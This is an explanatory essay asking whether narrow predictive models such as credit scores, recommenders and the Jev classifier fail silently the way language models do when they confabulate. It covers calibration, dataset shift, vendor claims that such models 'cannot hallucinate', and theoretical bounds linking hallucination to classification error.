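# Do narrow predictive models fail silently, as language models do when they confabulate?

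## Predictive models, confabulation and silent failure

A narrow predictive model is a machine learning model that makes one kind of prediction and outputs a number, a label or a ranking from a fixed set. Banks use such models to score borrowers, streaming services to order their catalogues, and phone companies to predict which customers are about to leave. A large language model generates text, a word or part of a word at a time, on whatever subject a user raises. It is known to hallucinate, or confabulate, which means it produces false statements that sound as fluent and confident as true ones.

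Narrow predictive models make errors, some of which go unnoticed for months. These models do not write statements, and some vendors sell them as unable to hallucinate. Whether their unnoticed errors are the same kind of failure as confabulation depends largely on what "same kind" means.

### What goes in and what comes out

A credit-scoring model takes in facts about a borrower, such as payment history and current debt, and gives the lender a single number, an estimate of how likely the borrower is to fall more than 90 days behind on a debt within the next two years. A recommender takes in what a user has watched, bought or skipped and returns the items in a catalogue in order, usually by the estimated chance that the user will choose each one. A behaviour model takes in a record of someone's past actions and returns the probability of a particular next action. For example, a phone company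 might use a customer's calls, complaints and contract date to estimate the probability that the customer will cancel within a month.

In all these cases the developers fix the set of possible outputs in advance, so a recommender can't invent a film that isn't in the catalogue. Rathkopf (2025) builds an argument on this difference in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*. A classifier has discrete outputs and well-defined types of error, so researchers can vary its inputs and map where it goes wrong. They can find out, for example, that a model for reading X-rays does badly on underexposed images. A generative model produces text, images or molecular structures, which can be wrong in countless ways. Narrow models therefore have a real advantage when developers look for errors, but we can infer little from it about whether anybody notices a particular error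 in daily use.

### Confabulation

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the day and month of Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. All three answers were in the requested format, and none showed any sign of doubt.

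The American standards agency NIST, in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), defines "confabulation" as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that a wrong answer with an "I'm not sure" attached is different and less dangerous, because a confident wrong answer gives the reader no cue to check it. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, although 23 of the 24 first authors they surveyed thought that researchers should distinguish confident errors from hedged ones.

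Most people say "hallucination" rather than "confabulation". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without a stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. They find "confabulation" closer to what happens, because it means a false memory that fills a gap, without any intent to deceive. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, reach the same view, but stress that the likeness to patients lies in observable behaviour and that the mechanisms differ fundamentally. *Confabulation* (2024) points out that both terms are human analogies from psychiatry, so the newer word does not fully solve the problem. Rathkopf keeps "hallucination" because everyone already uses it. "Confabulation" seems the better choice for a comparison with credit scores, if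 only because it directs attention to a gap in information and what the model puts there.

Some researchers define confabulation more narrowly, in conflicting ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve the word for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, changing with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Kim and colleagues reserve it for answers that stay wrong and express no doubt however one rephrases the question. A misconception that a model repeats every time is therefore a confabulation under Kim and colleagues' definition but not under Farquhar and colleagues'. The word is most useful here in its broad sense of a plausible, specific and false output that carries no sign of uncertainty.

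### Calibration and discrimination

A wrong probability is harder to detect than a wrong birthday. If a lender gives a borrower a 5% chance of default and the borrower defaults, the score may still have been right, because one in twenty borrowers with that score is expected to default. Errors in probabilities show up across groups of borrowers, where there are two different things to check.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Kalai and colleagues cite the statistician Philip Dawid's test for weather forecasters: it should rain on about a fraction *t* of the days given a forecast of *t*, for any probability *t*. Discrimination is how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, regardless of the exact probabilities it gives them. A model that gives every applicant a 5% risk of default, in a population where 5% default, is perfectly calibrated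 but has no discrimination.

Suppose a lender's model gives each of 1,000 applicants a 5% risk of default. The lender expects 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7, so anything from 36 to 64 defaults would be unremarkable. Then the economy worsens and 100 borrowers default. The true risk was twice what the model predicted, yet every score was in the normal range, and the model would have given the same person the same score in a good year.

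The ranking may have survived intact. Say the lender also scored 1,000 people at 2% and another 1,000 at 10%, and the downturn doubled defaults in every group:

| Score | Applicants | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 40 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |

A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter had a riskier score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting as half. In this example it would have been 0.67 if defaults had come in as expected, and it is 0.68 with the actual defaults. An analyst who tracked only the ranking would conclude that the model had improved very slightly, even though every probability it produced that year was half what it should have been.

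Real credit scores behave somewhat like this. FICO, the company behind a widely used American credit score, reports that its ranking of borrowers holds across economic cycles while the odds of repayment at a given score shift. It adds that the score is not designed to give a fixed estimate of risk. As evidence for the ranking, FICO cites the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how far apart the scores of good and bad payers lie, and which it describes as very stable for more than six years. Because FICO sells the score, its claim about the ranking deserves more skepticism than its statement that the odds shift. If the odds do shift, part of the error in a downturn can be the fault of a lender who read the ranking as a probability.

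A well-calibrated model can still make confident errors, which are wrong outputs to which it gave a high probability. If a perfectly calibrated classifier labels 1,000 medical images with 95% confidence each, it mislabels about 50, and those 50 have the same confidence score as the correct ones. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) call a wrong prediction with a high confidence score a "silent failure". This is the closest thing in a narrow model to a language model stating a false birthday, because a single output is definitely wrong and nothing distinguishes it from a correct one.

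### Two sources of uncertainty

The model may output a 5% probability of default because its training data included 10,000 borrowers much like this one, of whom 500 defaulted. It could also output 5% if the data included almost nobody like this one, because that is what the fitted formula happens to give.

With 10,000 similar borrowers in the data, the remaining uncertainty is mostly irreducible. Nothing on the application form settles whether the applicant will lose a job next spring, and more records of the same kind wouldn't help. A new kind of input might, so "irreducible" always means irreducible given these inputs. With almost no similar borrowers, most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance, which more or better data would remove. Researchers usually call the first kind "aleatoric" and the second "epistemic". Uncertainty about Kalai's birthday is purely ignorance, since the date has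 been fixed for decades. Kalai and colleagues use "epistemic uncertainty" for this situation, in which the training data lack the necessary knowledge.

The lender can't tell from the 5% alone which situation it is in, and the sensible responses differ. A lender can price irreducible uncertainty, but ignorance is a reason for the model to abstain, either by declining to answer or by passing the case to a person. A language model can at least write "I don't know", whereas a scoring model can abstain only if its developers have added that option to its fixed set of outputs or built a separate check around it.

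### Three ways for the data to change

The downturn in the lender's example is a case of dataset shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. X denotes the inputs and Y the outcome. Dataset shift has three standard forms, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) explains which of them an observer can detect before any outcomes are known.

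| What shifts | Example for a lender | Visible without outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs, P(X) | After a campaign at universities, applicants are younger | Yes |
| The base rate, P(Y) | Defaulters are more common but look as they always did | Partly |
| The relation, P(Y given X) | The same sort of applicant now defaults more often | No |

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) uses *p* for the distribution in training and *q* for the one in use, over inputs *x* and outcomes *y*. In a pure shift in the inputs, *q*(x, y) = *q*(x)*p*(y | x), so new kinds of people arrive, but each kind behaves as before. In a pure shift in the base rate, *q*(x, y) = *q*(y)*p*(x | y), so the mix of defaulters and payers changes, but each group looks as before. A shift in the base rate is partly visible because, as defaulters become more common, more applicants resemble past defaulters and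 the average score drifts towards higher risk. When the inputs shift far enough, the model has to extrapolate to inputs unlike any in its training data.

The lender's bad year was mainly due to a shift in the relation between applications and defaults. The same kinds of people applied and received the same scores, but they defaulted more often, which raised the overall default rate. No check on the application forms could have found this, since the forms had not changed. Solozobov tested this kind of monitoring on about 590,000 card transactions by injecting artificial shifts and then withholding the fraud labels for 30 to 180 days. The monitors detected the shifts in the inputs every time, but missed the shift in the relation when the inputs stayed the same, as expected in theory.

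### When is a failure silent?

Rabanser and colleagues observe that machine learning systems "tend to fail silently" when they meet unexpected inputs, rather than giving warnings as one might hope software would. People use the phrase in several ways. Here, a silent failure is an error that neither the output itself nor routine monitoring reveals when it happens. Three tests make this definition more precise, and an error can pass one and fail another.

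One test of whether a failure is silent is whether the output still looks valid. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 sources, describes systems that stay available and return technically valid responses while their predictions get worse. Ordinary software monitoring watches for crashes, delays and error messages, which these systems don't produce. The lender's 5% scores and the three birthdays also look valid, so both failures are silent by this test.

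Another question is whether the model gives any warning that it may be wrong. The language model's birthday answers contained no expression of doubt. A credit model's 5% score expresses doubt about the borrower, but nothing in it indicates that the 5% might itself be badly off. The language model does give some warning when asked three times, because it gives three different dates, and Farquhar and colleagues built their method for detecting confabulations on that kind of disagreement. An ordinary credit model returns the same score for the same application however often the lender runs it, so repetition gives no such warning.

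A predictive model's errors can also go unnoticed when the outcome arrives late or never. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the example of a loan default that comes months after the decision, and also covers cases in which the outcome stays hidden because the model rejected the applicant. Solozobov calls the wait a "blind period". For rejected applicants, it never ends. If a lender refuses a loan because the model overestimated the applicant's risk, nobody will find out that the applicant would have repaid. Recommenders get clicks within seconds, but clicks are an imperfect measure of what users want. Naveed and colleagues mention the case of a recommender whose measured accuracy holds steady while its users grow less satisfied.

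In terms of timing, a false birthday is much easier to expose than a wrong loan prediction, because the right answer already exists. A reader who suspected an error could look it up in a minute, but the false answer gives no reason for suspicion. A lender who suspects a prediction is wrong may have to wait two years to find out. Both kinds of model produce valid-looking output. Theory and evidence are needed to determine whether both also fail without warning, and whether the delay makes a narrow model's errors more or less hidden in practice than a language model's.

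## What the claim "cannot hallucinate" can mean

Some companies now advertise models that don't write text as free of hallucination. The clearest example is Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026), Almeida, the company's founder, writes that Jev "gives up string generation" and "can't hallucinate". Almeida also claims that Jev never returns a value of the wrong type, that its probabilities are calibrated, and that it "returns similar answers for similar inputs".

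SandboxAQ sells what it calls large quantitative models, which make predictions in chemistry, biology and physics. A diagram on its website shows a language model that interacts with the user and quantitative models that supply the answer. The quantitative models are labeled "No Hallucinations".

Determinism, a related selling point, means that a model gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. NEXUS, a model made by the company Fundamental, predicts things like demand, prices and customer departures from tables of business data. In its launch announcement, Fundamental (2026) promises more accurate predictions than older methods but doesn't mention determinism, so the claim that NEXUS is deterministic, though plausible, needs another source.

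### How Jev works

A developer sends Jev a "state" (the text or record to judge) and questions about it. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to its documentation describes three types of question. A Choice question asks for one option from a list the developer writes, and a Score question asks for a position on a scale whose levels the developer describes. A Noul question, whose name is short for Bernoulli (Willison 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*), asks whether a statement is true and returns a number between 0 and 1. Jev evaluates each question separately against the same state.

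Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) includes a real set of answers, recorded on 21 September. The state was a support ticket from a customer whose payouts had failed three times that week and who had to pay two contractors by Friday. Jev gave a probability of 0.97 that the ticket belonged with the billing team, 0.89 that the customer needed a reply the same day, and 0.07 that the customer was asking for a refund. On a four-step scale from calm (0) to angry (3), it gave 0.66 to "frustrated" (2). The average level was 2.34, so nearly all the remaining probability was on "angry".

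Choice and Score answers also come with a "confidence" value. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a profile of the company and its founder, this value summarizes how concentrated the probabilities are. It therefore doesn't check the answer independently, and it will be high whenever nearly all the probability is on one option, even a wrong one.

TypeSafe says it trains Jev to be calibrated, but it has published neither the model's weights nor the research behind it. In *Jev's Architecture Unmasked* (2026), Hume tries to infer the design from about 10,000 requests, using evidence such as how response times change with input length. Hume's best guess is that Jev is built like a language model up to the last stage, where it computes probabilities from its internal representation instead of generating words. Hume calls this speculative. Jev is broader than a credit-scoring model because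 developers can ask it about almost any text, but its outputs have the same form as those of a narrow predictive model. This makes it a fair test of what that form guarantees.

"Cannot hallucinate" could mean at least five things about such a model:

| Reading | Does it hold for Jev? |
|---|---|
| Every output is a permitted value | Yes, by construction |
| It never names something that doesn't exist | Only if the developer's question and options are sound |
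| It is never wrong | No |
| It is never wrong with high confidence | No; how rarely it happens is an empirical matter |
| It gives the same answer each time | Developers can build this in, but it has no bearing on truth |

### Permitted values

A typical classifier computes a number for each option on its list, converts the numbers to probabilities that add up to one, and returns the most probable option. It can't return an option that isn't on the list, because it computes no number for it. In *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model* (2026), Copes, a programmer, gives the example of a question about a product's category with the options "dev_tool", "course" and "unrelated". Jev can only return one of those three.

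Almeida points out that a single counterexample would refute this claim. In *Jev* (2026), Cornelißen, a German technology writer, reports that TypeSafe says in its own notes that the zero error rate in its chart follows from the design and was not measured. A guarantee by design is stronger than any number of successful trials, so the lack of measurement is not a weakness.

It also has practical value. Developers who use language models inside software have to check that the text came back in the right format and write extra code for when it didn't. With Jev they can leave that code out. An attacker who hides instructions in a support ticket might change which option Jev picks, but can't make it write a command that isn't on the list.

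None of this makes the answer true. A developer could in principle ask Jev to choose Adam Kalai's birthday from the 366 possible dates. Jev would return a real date in the right format, but so did DeepSeek-V3 in its three wrong answers. Those answers are one of the best-known recent examples of hallucination, so a permitted value can still be a hallucination.

The same thing happens with much simpler models. Google PAIR, a research group that publishes interactive explanations of machine learning, lets readers draw pictures for a model trained on handwritten digits. The model classifies whatever they draw as a digit, because it has no other classes. In *TypeSafe AI Jev* (2026), Neely, a technology adviser, calls Jev's claim "close to a definitional guarantee", because TypeSafe has narrowed what the model may do until the claim holds. This seems right, and it means the claim guarantees only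 that an output is on the developer's list, not that it is correct.

### Things that don't exist

Language models are notorious for citing court cases and articles that don't exist. A recommender with an up-to-date catalogue can't suggest a made-up item. It is therefore reasonable to say that a model "never invents anything" if all its options refer to real things.

A question can presuppose something false. If a doctor asks which of three drugs caused a patient's rash and the only options are those drugs, the model will give the highest probability to one of them even if a new soap caused the rash. The answer then names a real drug but implies a drug reaction that didn't happen. An option such as "none of these" would help if the developer thinks to include it and the model picks it when it applies.

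Labels can also describe events that never happened. Rathkopf mentions generative models for medical imaging that have added fracture-like lines to pictures of unbroken bones, a standard example of hallucination. If a classifier labels an X-ray of an unbroken bone "fracture", the doctor who reads the label also receives a report of a fracture that doesn't exist, even though the classifier has drawn nothing. The same applies to labels like "fraud" and "will default".

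New features can also change how safe a product's output format is. Version 1.14 of Jev added a fourth type of question, Box, which returns the coordinates of a rectangle around a target in an image. Any rectangle inside the image is a valid output, whether or not the target is there. SandboxAQ's label is harder still to take literally, because the company lists "Generative AI" among the scientific modules of its quantitative models for chemistry. Building a generative model for chemistry doesn't by itself prevent it from making things up. Rathkopf quotes a warning from the developers of AlphaFold 3, a generative model of molecular structure, that such models may "invent plausible-looking structure".

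### Errors and confident errors

TypeSafe's claim that Jev is calibrated implies that Jev is sometimes wrong, and TypeSafe doesn't claim otherwise. If answers given a probability of 80% are correct 80% of the time, one in five of them is wrong. A calibrated model could always be right only if it gave every answer a probability of 100%, which it can't do where some of the uncertainty is irreducible.

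"Cannot hallucinate" can also mean "never wrong with high confidence," which is closer to what people fear about confabulation. Taken strictly, this claim is false of Jev. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, found that answers with a stated probability of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time. Even a perfectly calibrated model would make some confident errors.

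A weaker but more useful version of the claim is that confident errors are as rare as the stated probabilities imply. This is a claim about calibration, and whether it is true depends on the data as well as the model. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, imagines two companies that define spam the same way but receive different mail. Suppose that 90% of the emails to which Jev gives a probability of 0.7 are spam at one company, and 50% are at the other. Jev returns the same number for the same email and question, so it can't be calibrated for both companies.

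One possible answer to Molas is that a developer could describe the company's mail in the state, and a good enough model would adjust its probabilities. Molas doubts that Jev does this reliably, citing a user's report that Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 probability of landing heads. That is only one anecdote, but the true probability was in the prompt. The title of Molas's post is stronger than its argument, since Molas accepts that a few hundred labelled examples from a company's own data can be enough to correct the probabilities. TypeSafe therefore can't establish calibration once for all its customers, and a customer who hasn't tested Jev on its own data doesn't know how often the confident answers are wrong.

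### The same answer each time

A model with fixed parameters and no randomness in how it produces outputs will give the same output for the same input, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Most credit scores work this way. This consistency lasts only while the model stays the same. Copes's sample request specifies the model as "jev-latest", a name that presumably points to a newer model after each update, so the same request could return a different answer a month later.

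Repeatability helps when a customer appeals against a decision, because the lender can rerun the model and see what it did. But it is not evidence that the decision was right. A program that answers "1 January" to every question about a birthday is repeatable and wrong for nearly everybody. Repeatability only requires outputs to agree with each other, not with the world, and a program can also give true answers without being repeatable.

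Determinism may even make errors harder to notice, because a deterministic model can't reveal an error by giving conflicting answers to the same question, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three different birthdays. Some scientific models use randomness for this reason. GenCast, a generative weather model that Rathkopf discusses, produces many forecasts from different random starting points, and forecasters treat disagreement among them as a sign that the prediction is unreliable. In GenCast's evaluation, the spread of the forecasts stayed close to the size of the errors over a range of forecast periods.

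Almeida's phrase "similar answers for similar inputs" describes a different property, stability under small changes. Stability is usually good, because a misplaced comma shouldn't change a decision. But "I want a refund" and "I don't want a refund" are also similar inputs, and they need different answers. And if a stable model misjudges one kind of applicant, it will tend to misjudge all applicants of that kind in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel out.

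### Can users discard the weak answers?

Cornelißen's main objection to the slogan is that a model which always picks a permitted value can consistently pick the wrong one. The failure is silent because the format is correct, so the software that receives the value won't detect the error. TypeSafe reasonably replies that Jev returns a probability with every answer, so the software doesn't have to accept them all. Almeida argues that a model which does a task correctly 95% of the time can't automate it if nobody can tell which 5% it gets wrong.

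Probabilities carry information that labels leave out. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* gives the example of two patients whose eye scans indicate a 0.1% and a 30% chance of disease. A model that output only labels would label both healthy, but a doctor who saw the probabilities would probably order further tests for the second. Copes's sample program also uses a probability to decide what to do. It replies to an email automatically if the probability that it is a sponsorship inquiry is above 0.9 and the product is a developer tool. It puts all other emails in a queue for a person.

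Suppose a company uses Jev to sort 10,000 messages. Jev gives 8,000 of its answers a probability of 0.99 and the other 2,000 a probability of 0.6. If Jev is calibrated, the first group contains about 80 errors and the second about 800. By sending every answer with a probability below 0.9 to a person, the company cuts the error rate among automatic decisions from 8.8% to 1%. It couldn't do this without extra work if it used a language model that wrote equally fluent text for all 10,000 messages.

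Now suppose that the answers at 0.99 are right only 95% of the time. The company still sends 2,000 messages to its staff and nothing looks different, but 400 errors get through instead of 80. Raising the threshold to 0.98 would catch none of them. A threshold removes only the errors that have low probabilities, so the remaining errors are all confident ones, in messages that no person will read.

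Rathkopf considers a more general form of this worry, that if a model's picture of the world is inaccurate, its confidence scores may be untrustworthy too. The scores can still be trusted, even if they are sometimes wrong, as long as they track accuracy across a wide range of cases. Researchers can check this against experiments, and AlphaFold's scores have passed such checks. This seems a sufficient defense of AlphaFold, but it rests on the record of one particular score. It gives a company no reason to trust confidence scores on messages for which nobody has done the checking.

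A person who does examine a confident answer may also have little evidence to judge it by. Willison observes that if Jev marks a message as spam, the output doesn't show which part of the message was responsible. Language models can at least write out reasons. Neely accepts that these reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but considers them the closest thing outsiders have to an audit trail. On this point a narrow output is worse than a fluent one, because a reader can't look up a score of 0.97 the way they could look up a court case that a language model invented.

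### Do classifiers err differently?

A defender of the slogan could say that "hallucination" is the wrong word for a classifier's mistakes. The best argument for this comes from Rathkopf, who calls an error a "corrosive hallucination" if it meets two conditions. First, it changes somebody's conclusions or decisions and is not a deliberate simplification such as the frictionless planes in physics textbooks. Second, researchers cannot anticipate it, meaning that they know no systematic way to find out when it is more likely.

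Generative models are prone to errors of this kind because they have so many possible outputs. A protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^130 possible sequences, and no training set covers more than a tiny fraction of them. These models also tend to learn local patterns better than global ones, so each piece of a generated protein might be chemically sound while the whole folds into an unstable shape. A label, by contrast, can be wrong in only a limited number of ways. The messages in Islam's test fall into 77 categories, so there are 77 × 76 = 5,852 ways to mistake one category for another, and a computer can count every one of them in a table.

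The argument shows that classifiers are easier to test. It is more doubtful that it shows their errors are of a different kind, because a classifier's inputs can be as varied as a generative model's outputs. Rathkopf calculates that a 12-megapixel image has about 10^86,000,000 possible configurations, to show how much can go wrong when a model generates images. But a model that reads X-rays has a similarly large space of possible inputs. Having only two labels doesn't limit the number of ways an image can lead to the wrong one. Researchers can discover that a model does badly on underexposed images by varying the exposure, but only if they think to test for it.

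Some errors, like those in the lender's bad year, won't show up no matter how thoroughly researchers vary the inputs. The lender's errors changed decisions and weren't deliberate. How hard they were to anticipate depends on what the lender knew about the economy, and has little to do with the number of possible outputs.

Generating and classifying are also less distinct than they seem. A language model picks each word, or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary, so its output at every step is a permitted value. Willison describes jevchat, a program by Kyle Pena that turns Jev into a chatbot by repeatedly having it choose the next symbol. By Willison's account the chatbot is terrible, but each of its choices satisfies TypeSafe's guarantee, and the resulting sentence can still be false. Kalai and colleagues derive a mathematical relation between errors in generating text and errors in classifying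 it.

Rathkopf's main thesis is that scientists can make generative models reliable by building physical constraints into the training and screening the outputs. Rathkopf explicitly declines to endorse the view that only narrow models can be trusted. If these methods work, a generative model inside a careful workflow may produce fewer harmful surprises than a classifier that nobody checks.

### A system that doesn't hallucinate

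It is possible to build a system that doesn't hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe one that consists of a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold, because that question is in the database, and it can add 3 and 8. It responds "I don't know" to everything else.

The system never fills a gap with a guess, but it could still repeat a wrong answer that somebody entered in the database. A person could find that mistake by reading the entries.

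Like Jev, it has a limited range of outputs, but its rule for when to answer is what protects it. Before answering, a program can check exactly whether a question is in the database or an expression is valid arithmetic. A database that instead returned the entry nearest to any question would have the same range of answers, but might give the symbol for gold to somebody who asked about silver.

A classifier has no such check. Its developers can add "I don't know" as an option, and often should, but choosing that option is one more prediction that can be wrong. The model may still pick a confident label for an input about which it has no information. Developers could restrict a classifier to inputs that exactly match its training data, but that would turn it into a database. People use predictive models to get answers about cases that nobody has recorded yet, and predicting those cases carries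 a risk of error.

### What a safety claim has to name

Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, says in *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* that anyone who uses machine learning in a critical system must be able to argue and prove that the risk is acceptably low. This requires specifying the harm, the conditions under which the system will operate, and how often the harm may occur. The claim "cannot hallucinate" leaves out the harm and the conditions, and implies a rate of zero.

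The guarantee that a model returns only permitted values can meet this standard for a modest harm. A vendor could claim that its model will never crash a customer's software by returning a malformed value, whatever the input. This is a respectable safety claim, and the design supports it. A shop could similarly claim that its recommender will never offer a product that doesn't exist, as long as it also says who removes old products from the catalogue and how quickly. Repeatability might support a claim about audits of a named version of a model, but not a claim about wrong decisions.

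No vendor could honestly claim that its model is never wrong, but it could usefully claim a limit on how often the model's confident decisions are wrong. For example, a bank might state that, of the customers' English messages about cards that its model routes with a probability above 0.95, at most 1 in 200 goes to the wrong team. Such an error could leave someone with a stolen card waiting in the wrong queue. The claim could be false, and the bank can test it on a sample of its own messages.

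It would also need an expiry date or a way to detect change. Fraunhofer IESE warns that dataset shift can significantly affect a model's reliability. If the bank launches a new card and customers start writing about problems that are new to the model, the old test no longer supports the bound, even though the model will keep returning permitted values with high probabilities.

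## Theory: how confabulation relates to classification error

Anyone with access to a language model's probabilities can use them to sort true statements from false ones, accepting those with a high enough probability and rejecting the rest. If this method sorts badly, the model must also generate false statements at a certain rate. Kalai and colleagues proved a version of this in 2025, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) restated it in *Nature* with new experiments. Because the result ties confabulation to ordinary classification error, it is the obvious starting point for a theory that covers both language models and narrow predictive models such as credit scores.

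### The Is-It-Valid problem

Let X be the set of all plausible statements on some subject, divided into a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors. The training text comes from a distribution *p* that contains no errors. This assumption favors the model, since real training text contains many. The trained model has its own distribution over statements, *p̂*, and its error rate, err, is the probability that a statement it generates lies in E.

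"Is-It-Valid" is an imaginary exam. For each question the examiner flips a coin. On heads the examiner draws a valid statement from *p*, and on tails picks one from E, with all errors equally likely. The candidate must say which kind it is. A language model can sit this exam if somebody looks up the probability *p̂* of the statement and answers "valid" whenever it exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The share of wrong answers is err_iiv. The theorem is

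err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the probability the model puts on the statements above the threshold and the probability the training distribution puts on them. It is a weak test of calibration, a bit like checking a weather forecaster only on days when the forecast exceeded one fixed level.

The proof treats the two sides of the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier's mistakes on the exam are errors that it accepts. Each such error appears on the exam with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, more than twice as often.

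Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid statements it rejects. If such statements make up 20% of real text, they make up 10% of the exam, and a calibrated model also puts 20% of its output below the threshold. The model gives each valid statement there a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the output, and the rest of the 20% must be errors.

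### A worked case with birthdays

Suppose real text mentions 1,000 people's birthdays equally often and always correctly, but the training data include only 800 of them. The model assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to each of those 800 birthdays. For each of the other 200 people, it spreads 1/1,000 evenly over 365 dates, so each date gets 1/365,000.

There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors, so the threshold is 1/364,000. The model gives each statement about the 200 people a probability just below that. The classifier therefore rejects their true birthdays, which make up 10% of the exam, and gets everything else right. The model and the training distribution both put 80% of their probability on statements above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.1 − 1,000/364,000, or 0.197. The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 0.199.

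A second model might never mention the 200 people. It would avoid all errors by no longer matching the text it learned from. All its output would be above the threshold, compared with 80% of real text, so δ would be 0.2 and the bound would drop just below zero. An error rate of zero is therefore consistent with the theorem.

Standard training works against that solution. The first stage of training minimizes log loss, also called cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving low probability to text that occurs. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of this loss as all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down together. If δ isn't zero, some rescaling would reduce the loss. The bound therefore applies mainly to base models, which have had only this first stage. Later training can make a model less calibrated and more truthful. Kalai and colleagues also stress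 that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a language model can abstain.

### Facts that appear once

Nobody knows what share of the world's birthdays is missing from a training set. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate such quantities, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of items in a sample that appear exactly once. It works because when one of these items is removed, the rest of the sample doesn't contain it, just as if it were new. The share of such items is therefore a good guess at how often the next item from the same source will be new.

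Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this to statements such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. They call these facts arbitrary, because no rule would let a reader work out the ones that are missing. The 2025 paper adds questions and "I don't know" answers to the theory. Its "singleton rate", sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. For birthdays, with a probability of at least 99%,

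err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20% of the examples are singletons, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. How close this minimum is to 20% depends on the amount of data. The formula gives 18% with 100 million examples, but only 8% with one million.

The unavoidable errors concern birthdays the model has never seen, and the number of singletons only indicates how many of those there are. A model can still get the singletons right, because it can memorize a birthday it has seen once.

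The bound also does not explain some well-known hallucinations. Language models have been notorious for inventing references, but books and articles usually appear many times in training data, on CVs, web pages and reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors could come from a poor model, one that fails to store or represent what the data contain.

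In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the 2024 bound on training sets in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. The facts were entries from the film database IMDb, each with an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. Their simplest models chose each item in an entry based only on the item before it. After training on 10,000 entries, a model generated another 10,000. As the share of facts that appeared once in training went from 0% to 100%, the share of generated entries that were false rose in roughly a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

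A perfectly calibrated model should have reached nearly 100%. The models became less calibrated as singletons grew more common. The bound subtracts miscalibration, so the result doesn't contradict it. Miao and Kearns used the bound as a guide and didn't strictly check the inequality. Their experiment is good evidence that rare facts cause hallucination, but weaker evidence for the exact rate.

They also trained small, older language models on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by roughly 40% in one of these models, T5-Small. The repetition made the model overconfident about some facts, so it produced uncertain ones less often. The theory predicts this trade-off between calibration and truth. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucinations, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8–10%.

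### Two options

Nothing so far applies directly to a yes/no predictor. A yes/no question has one wrong answer for every right one, so |V|/|E| is 1. Even a classifier that flips coins has an err_iiv of only 0.5, which makes the main bound zero at best. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions with C options, exactly one of them right:

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt(G)

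G is the family of classifiers formed by taking any model of a given design and accepting the answers to which it gives a probability above any fixed threshold. The lowest misclassification rate in G is opt(G). With two options, the factor multiplying opt(G) is 1, so err ≥ opt(G).

To prove this for two options, suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.3, and an analyst picks the threshold at random between 0 and 1. The resulting classifier rejects the right answer 30% of the time and accepts the wrong one 30% of the time, so on average it misclassifies 30% of cases. The model has the same error rate if it samples its answers according to their probabilities. Some threshold must do at least as well as the average, so the best classifier in the family can't be worse than the model.

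Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem with trigram models, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. In their example, the model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". It uses only the words "out of", so it can't distinguish the two sentences. The lowest possible misclassification rate is one half, so the model must be wrong at least half the time.

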